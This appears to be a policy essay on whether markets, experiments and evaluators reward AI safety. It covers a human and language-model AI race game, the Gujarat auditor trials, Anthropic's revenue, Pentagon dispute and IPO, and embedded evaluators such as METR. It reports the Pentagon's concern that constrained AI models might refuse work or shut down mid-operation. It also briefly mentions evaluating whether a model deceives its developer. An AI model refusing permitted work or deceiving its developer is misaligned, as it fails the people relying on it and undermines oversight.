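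Customer demand should therefore encourage reliable answers and protection of the customer's own data. It gives developers much less reason to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, since the product works equally well for ordinary customers without that safeguard. Some measures protect both customers and outsiders. For example, monitoring that stops an AI agent from deleting a client's files may also stop it from breaking into someone else's computer, but customers will pay only for as much monitoring as they need themselves. Lawsuits and scandals can make customers care more about harm to others, and real customers may be less selfish than those in the models. But developers can sell reliability as "safety", so higher sales of "safer" products would not by themselves show that outsiders were better protected.

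## What controlled experiments show

Race models assume that a company with little chance of winning takes more risks, and models of inspection assume that inspectors cut corners when they lose nothing by it. Experiments can test both assumptions by giving people different incentives and comparing what they do. In two recent studies, first paid volunteers and then language models played a simplified AI race. An older study in India changed who chose and paid the inspectors of real factories.

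### A race between paid volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If the two players chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

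The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, or the two players split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

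The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table compares how often people chose to be unsafe after the first round with what two players could expect to earn, calculated from the rules, in a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 64% | 59 | 61.2 |
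| **60%** | 56% | 59 | 27.2 |
| **90%** | 56% | 59 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two reckless players would expect to earn almost nine-tenths less than two careful ones, yet people still chose to be unsafe more than half the time. The prize helps explain why. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who is unsafe once in nine rounds wins the full 100 points and faces only a 10% chance of losing them. That player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

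Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference between them. They added the 10% group afterwards. People in that group behaved unsafely somewhat more often, but they also took part later and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically clear after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The experiment is weak evidence that larger penalties make people more careful, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

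### Copying a rival and falling behind

A player's attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice between gambles, did not predict how often that player was unsafe. The rival's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round as if the rival had been safe. For a player who is unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move, this means being unsafe about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

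Position in the race had a smaller and less consistent effect, which depended on what both players had just done. The next table converts the researchers' main regression into percentages. For ease of comparison, it assumes that a player level with the rival chooses to be unsafe half the time.

| Choices in the previous round | One step ahead | Level | One step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both safe** | 43% | 50% | 57% |
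| **Player safe, rival unsafe** | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| **Player unsafe, rival safe** | 54% | 50% | 46% |
| **Both unsafe** | 55% | 50% | 45% |

Players who had just been safe took more risks when they were behind, as the paper's title suggests, while players who had just been unsafe took fewer. The regression directly tests only the first pattern. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis omits players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

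The rules of the game may hide part of the effect. Both players move forward in every round, so a player can get ahead only by being unsafe more often than the other. The leaders therefore include many people who were already inclined to take risks, which would make leading look more dangerous than it is.

There is good reason to expect people who are behind to take more risks. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose can earn 1.4 extra points per round by playing unsafely, at no risk. In Jensen and colleagues' model of cheaper computing power, a developer that is unlikely to win similarly has less to lose from a disaster. If real companies respond the same way, a reserved advantage that puts one company ahead gives the companies behind it a reason to cut precautions.

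The effect of the rival's last move suggests that if a reserved advantage let the favoured company stay safe, and it did so visibly, it might encourage its rivals to stay safe as well. But the researchers didn't control what anyone's rival did, so the link may be partly a coincidence of how each race developed.

Nobody in the experiment received a subsidy or a head start, so it did not directly test a reserved advantage. A direct test would give a randomly chosen player a head start of a few steps and observe how the other responded. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. Fernández Domingos and Han reasonably recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they did not vary it.

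### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI models played the same game. It was published in August 2026 by a larger group that included both researchers. In the main comparison, seven models each produced 60 records of play. Over the first five rounds, people chose to be unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

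Each model also behaved much more uniformly than people did. A computer program sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

The models also reacted differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe choices fell from 100% to 72% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost all the time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues compare these results with an evolutionary model of the game, which at its main setting predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at those three risk levels. People's choices changed far less sharply, which is a reason for caution about the precise thresholds in evolutionary models of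 AI races.

When a short description in the prompt presented the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The description could also reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in the lead. With a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was in the lead.

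A model may also choose a move without understanding the game. The researchers questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state after a round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison didn't take this test and may well have done better. Until someone tests them, their cautious play could be a reaction to the word "unsafe" as much as a judgement about risk.

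Neither the volunteers nor the models can stand in for a company's board. The volunteers had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, and their risks affected only themselves. A board takes advice, answers to investors and regulators, and can negotiate with rivals. Its decisions may also risk harm to millions of people who have no say in them. Directors might be more careful than the volunteers for that reason, or less careful because a successful release is worth billions. The models have no stake in the outcome, and the researchers could change the models' behaviour by editing the prompt.

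The human experiment is more useful as a check on the theory. It shows that ordinary people often take large risks to win a race even when both players would do better by being careful, and that they tend to take more risks when their opponent does. Finding out whether companies do the same requires evidence about companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on inspectors' independence took place in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included several safeguards: auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

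Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards did not work. They sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the limit. Many of the false figures were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention. Some auditors had probably not taken the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit and doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000.

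The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the re-checks.

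False reports that a plant was within the limit fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest people. But some dishonesty remained, as auditors at the plants in the new system put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

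The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed a lot to the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

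The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The rise was small because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many of them remained over the limit. These plants had the most reason to cut because honest reports put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator ordered a plant's power cut off, or threatened closure, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit.

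A similar pattern would be likely in AI, where a law that punished only the most dangerous conduct might improve the worst developers without changing the rest.

### What the experiment shows about each part

The comparison between the two groups of plants is good evidence that the four changes worked as a package, but it can't show how much each one contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Auditors' fees also nearly doubled, so auditors had more to lose if the regulator excluded them. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given clear answers.

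Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, but only at plants in the new system. This suggests that the payments themselves made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that re-checks had a separate effect is more tentative. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the new system.

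Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, payment from a central fund would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. If nobody re-checked the readings, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and still invent the figures. These arguments are persuasive, but the experiment did not test them.

The Gujarat results are sometimes relevant to proposals that copy only one of the four changes, but they don't show that such a proposal would work. A pooled levy on AI developers, for example, would reproduce only the central fund. It would lack the re-checks, which provided a way to discover what an inspector had missed. Bova and colleagues' preferred payment rule also needs a way to do this.

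The experiment also did not test whether inspecting one plant affects its competitors. The researchers used the plants outside the new system as a baseline, so if those plants had cleaned up too, the measured effect would have been smaller.

The experiment lasted two years, and auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them if it had run longer. For those two years, the researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but the cost estimate includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

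### More frequent inspections

The same four economists also tested more frequent inspections by the regulator's own staff. They ran this experiment at the same time as the one on auditors but published it later, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, and the researchers required it to assign the extra visits at random. The plants became only slightly more likely to obey the limits.

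The extra visits probably did so little because they went to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations based on a model of these choices, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

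Random assignment had very different results in the two experiments. Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from choosing a lenient one, while assigning visits at random stopped inspectors from going where they suspected a problem. An AI law could have an agency pick the evaluators, so that companies can't choose lenient ones, and still let the evaluators decide what to examine. A contract that limits evaluators to a fixed list of tests gives up some of the benefit of their judgement.

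### What AI evaluation lacks

Gujarat's engineers could re-check an auditor's readings because both measured the same physical quantity with the same equipment. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke and the engineers found 400, the difference needed explaining. AI evaluators have no comparable measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer or help with a terrorist attack. Two honest evaluators could use different tests and reach different conclusions, so paying them to agree might only lead them to use the same test.

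Re-checks would work better for narrower claims, such as the result of a published test. A second evaluator could repeat the test, which would catch a false report of the result but wouldn't establish that the model was safe.

The plants also had a legal limit to meet, which for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the regulator had the power to enforce its rules. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An honest AI evaluator has no such limit to compare a model with, and at present can usually only embarrass the company. The draft SAFE AI Act would add government standards and a power to block releases, but its drafters would still have to decide what to measure.

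Finally, there were hundreds of similar plants, about 90% in textiles, so the researchers could compare large groups and treat differences between individual plants as noise. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a change at one of them after evaluators arrived could just as easily be due to a new product, a scandal or a new head of safety.

The shortage of evaluators is also a problem for random assignment. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year. If only three organisations are qualified to examine a frontier developer, random assignment gives the developer a one-in-three chance of getting the one it prefers. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should probably last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. This probably applies to AI companies too, despite the risk that evaluators grow too close to the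 companies they examine.

Researchers could still run experiments inside AI companies by randomising units that are more numerous than companies, such as safety tests. An agency could have a second team repeat a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, and tell the first team in advance about only half of those. If the first team's results were more accurate when it expected a check, that would be evidence from AI itself that re-checks improve accuracy. The experiment would not show whether rival developers became more careful.

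## Whether customers, staff and investors reward safety

A more careful AI developer can gain a market advantage if customers choose its products, researchers choose to work for it, or investors pay more for its shares. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company and published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its commercial success is evidence of a reward for safety only if safety explains that success better than a good product or high pay does.

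### What business customers are buying

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital. About 85% comes from businesses. InterCapital also cites estimates that Anthropic's model, Claude, has 42% to 54% of the business market for AI coding, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

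A company with a reputation for safety can evidently sell a great deal, but its customers may be paying for other things. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, counts more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. It estimates that existing customers as a group spend at least 40% more each year than the year before. They must find Claude useful, but the spending figures don't show which of its qualities they value.

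Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models compared with competitors'. He says that users disliked several versions of Claude and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions data retention problems with one model, Fable, and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, customers were reacting to quality and perhaps to privacy. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, but it fits the simpler explanation that businesses buy the model that does their work best.

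Price also matters to business customers. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI, and 40% reported cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were realizing how much they spent on Claude. Bain's figure doesn't measure demand for safety, but a company disappointed with what it gets for its money is less likely to pay extra for precautions that mainly protect other people.

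Surveys that ask customers whether they value "safety" are also hard to interpret, because the word covers several things. A law firm might call a model safe because it rarely invents a precedent, because its supplier doesn't keep the firm's files, or because it refuses to help build a biological weapon. As Tsoy's model implies, a high score for "safety" could reflect only demand for accurate answers.

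A choice study can separate these meanings. Researchers would show purchasing managers pairs of AI models and independently vary the price, quality, error rate, privacy terms and safeguards against catastrophe. Suppose 60% of managers choose the model with stronger safeguards against biological weapons when prices are equal, and 50% choose it when it costs 5% more. The typical manager then values those safeguards at about 5% of the price. The same calculation for error rates would show whether reliability is worth more to managers. Managers may overstate what they would pay in a survey because they aren't spending money, so researchers would also need to compare the answers with real purchases.

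### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic's largest potential customer punished it for restricting how customers could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

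In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump also announced that month that he had ordered the whole federal government to give up Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

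Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

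On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

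On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

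The designation works like a purchasing preference in reverse. Any supplier can avoid the penalty by dropping the restriction, so the penalty, like an open advantage, puts pressure on every company that wants military work. In the two-company game, a penalty of 1 for being careful would raise each company's gain from being fast from 2 to 3. The comparison is imperfect because a limit on use is only one kind of safety practice, and both sides claimed to be protecting reliability. The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to work at a critical moment, while Anthropic thought AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

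Other customers' reactions are harder to establish. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It also warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Anthropic has reason to emphasise the damage while it challenges the designation in court, and it has legal reasons to tell investors about anything that might go wrong.

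Anthropic's sales nevertheless kept rising. According to InterCapital, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion early in the second quarter, soon after the designation, and to $47 billion by late May. The whole Pentagon contract was worth less than half a percent of the May figure. Anthropic may still have lost billions of dollars in sales, but customers did not leave in large enough numbers to stop its growth.

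The growth also doesn't show that customers admired the refusal, because demand for Claude was already rising rapidly. A better test would compare demand from businesses that sell to the military with demand from similar businesses that don't, before and after March. A drop only among military suppliers would reflect fear of the Pentagon. An unusual rise among the others, with no new model to explain it, would be better evidence that customers were rewarding Anthropic for its stand.

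### Pay, growth and the competition for staff

A focus on safety helped Anthropic recruit early on. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and most of the early staff came from the AI safety community (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Nolan also reports that the company now has more than 5,000 employees and has at times struggled to preserve its original culture.

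Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. For 5,000 people, that would be about $6 billion a year. Recruits may care about safety, but they may also want the money, the computing power or the chance to work on a leading model. The company's size is therefore weak evidence of how much they value its safety practices.

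Employee tenure figures can also mislead. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This doesn't by itself show rapid turnover, because a company that doubles its staff in nine months has the same median even if nobody leaves. OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have a longer median simply because it hired more slowly.

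A fair comparison would need the share of each company's staff at the start of a year who had left by the end, with safety researchers counted separately. Moves between companies would be better evidence. Suppose 30 safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in a year and 5 moved the other way, while product engineers moved equally in both directions. Higher pay or faster growth at Anthropic would probably have attracted the engineers too, so the difference would suggest that safety researchers chose employers partly on safety.

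A reputation for safety can attract an employee without keeping him, as one well-known case shows. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI to join Anthropic, then left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

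The share sale has also made many employees rich, and Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they will now leave. Money should matter less to them than before, so their decisions may better reflect what they think of Anthropic's safety work. But rich employees also retire and start companies, so many departures would not by themselves mean they had lost faith in that work.

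### The claim that recruits change rival companies

Amodei believes that Anthropic's recruiting also influences its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, X. When these people accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few have done so, almost always "other companies become much more interested in X". He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

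This is plausible, since any rival can win such recruits back by adopting X. But Amodei gives no figures and names no practice in this account, and his evidence has several gaps.

Recruits may tell their new employer what he wants to hear, or may have several reasons for joining and mention the most admirable one. Amodei hears from people who accepted, so he learns less about those who preferred a rival because it paid more or released models faster. A rival that becomes "interested" in X may only publish a policy about it, or may already have planned to adopt it because of a new law.

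Records from job candidates and the companies competing to hire them could partly show whether companies change their practices in response to candidates' complaints. An outside researcher could ask candidates for their reasons before they choose an employer, and record their competing offers, including pay. The researcher would then check whether rivals were quicker to adopt the practices that candidates mentioned than the ones they didn't. The records would need dates, because a practice that a rival adopted before hearing a complaint cannot be a response to it.

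Anthropic could also run an experiment with four rival companies and six safety practices, which make 24 company-practice pairs. For 12 pairs chosen at random, Anthropic would ask recruits who valued the practice to tell the company so. For the other 12, it would make no request. After a year, an outsider who didn't know which pairs had been chosen would check which practices each company had adopted.

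Even this would provide only weak evidence. Suppose the rivals adopted six of the 12 practices that recruits were asked to mention and two of the other 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Companies also hear about practices in other ways, which would make the two groups of practices more alike. A single year of recruitment probably couldn't settle the question, though several years of records might.

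Amodei thinks the race to the top works better when the careful company is in the lead, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, the rewards for safety did not fully make up for these losses, at least in the short term.

### Whether safety-minded people should work at frontier companies

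Some critics think that recruiting people who care about safety makes the problem worse, because their skills help the company build a better product and their presence reassures customers, legislators and other recruits. A researcher who joins to reduce the danger may instead make a dangerous race look responsible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

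Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made this case directly to employees on 8 October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to release. He quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which colleagues accept that the race will happen and concentrate on making their own work as safe as they can.

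Bengio is also recruiting readers for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Recruiting for LawZero gives him an interest in the outcome, but the organisation also addresses a practical objection, which is that people who leave need somewhere else to do safety research.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, especially employees' access to information and resources. Other defenders of staying add that a worried researcher can influence colleagues over lunch, report misconduct that outsiders would never see, and still be there if management changes its mind. If the worried people leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less.

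Whether safety staff should stay depends largely on whether they change decisions. A researcher who has delayed a release or forced a repair has a good argument for staying, much stronger than that of a researcher who expects to have influence later but can't name anything that would count as failure. It also depends on how hard they are to replace, since a company can easily replace a junior engineer but may struggle to replace one of a few experts in an important kind of test. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people whose work mainly improves products or reputations than for people who can stop something dangerous.

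Amodei's theory relies on recruits putting pressure on companies, which they can do only if they are prepared to work elsewhere. People who would never leave a frontier developer therefore weaken that pressure. But if Bengio mainly persuades people at the developers that care most about safety, those developers will lose staff while their less careful rivals lose few. A campaign aimed at all frontier companies could then reduce the most careful one's advantage in recruitment.

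### What investors pay for

Investors could reward safety by accepting a lower return from a careful company or by expecting it to avoid expensive accidents. PitchBook's June 2026 scorecard for Anthropic gives some idea of what investors consider. PitchBook rated the company 8.2 out of 10 on five factors: revenue quality (25% of the score), capital efficiency, governance and the durability of its competitive position (20% each), and independence in computing power (15%). Safety is not a separate factor. Even if the governance score depended entirely on safety, raising it from 5 to 10 would add only one point to the total.

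Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

These arrangements did not put investors off. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, though it had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. But investors may have bought the shares because they expected fast growth and thought the safety commitments would cost little. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks Anthropic encouraged investors to expect low safety costs by playing down both the danger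 and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right about that, Anthropic did not expect a costly commitment to safety to attract buyers.

The clearest market reaction so far was to sales. Before Anthropic's shares were listed, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in its value when news of its slower third quarter came out. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known that Anthropic's models were struggling.

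Now that the shares trade publicly, researchers can study safety news in the same way. An event study compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as other AI shares, and that on the day of a serious safety incident, other AI shares fall 3% and Anthropic's fall 5%. The fall in other AI shares would account for 3.6 points of Anthropic's fall. The remaining 1.4 points would be worth $14 billion for a company valued at $1 trillion. A loss of that size would give managers a strong reason to prevent the next incident.

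One event would prove little about a company whose market value can fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in nine days, so researchers would need to average over many events. They would also need to separate incidents that harmed customers from those that harmed outsiders, because investors might care only about lost sales and lawsuits.

Share prices are least useful for encouraging companies to prevent the worst harms. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have no financial reason to pay more for a company that prevents losses the public would bear. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

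## What has happened to independent safety staff inside AI companies

Customers and investors who want to reward safety depend on people who have inside access to a developer. Until 2026, almost all of those people were the developer's own employees. Outside evaluators now also work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms at each company.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. The company gave them four years to solve the main technical problems and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

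This promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. Outsiders had no way to check whether the team received the promised amount. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received it and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said the change would integrate safety work with the rest of its research, and Altman agreed that the company had more to do. Safety researchers in product teams may well have more influence over products. But once they are spread around the company, they have no separate budget for a board to protect or an outsider to inspect.

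In the same month, Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. In October 2024 the company also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers, left partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too tight for him. In both cases, management chose the staff, paid them, closed the team and controlled publication.

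### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. The team received company hardware and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team can.

METR writes its own conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto their publication, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive information. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions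 about the risk. Readers have to trust METR's judgement where the evidence stays secret.

Access also does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

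### Accenture's paid role

On 18 September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, to attack its newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Unlike METR, Accenture takes money from Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

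That is an average of at least $200 million a year each. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in 2025, so it could survive losing the work much more easily than a small evaluator with one client could. Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic are a greater concern. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a harsh report could damage its relationship with an important supplier.

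Anthropic said in an October statement that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, or depend on that company financially or operationally. It is doubtful at best that Accenture meets this standard. When Anthropic announced the deal, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better and said it was paying directly because neither existed yet. That is a fair reason for a temporary arrangement, but the deal is for five years.

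### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR published its largest assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to make each model safe. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Anthropic announced the new access. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

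METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main evidence was an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

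When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The tests are also becoming too easy to measure further progress well.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

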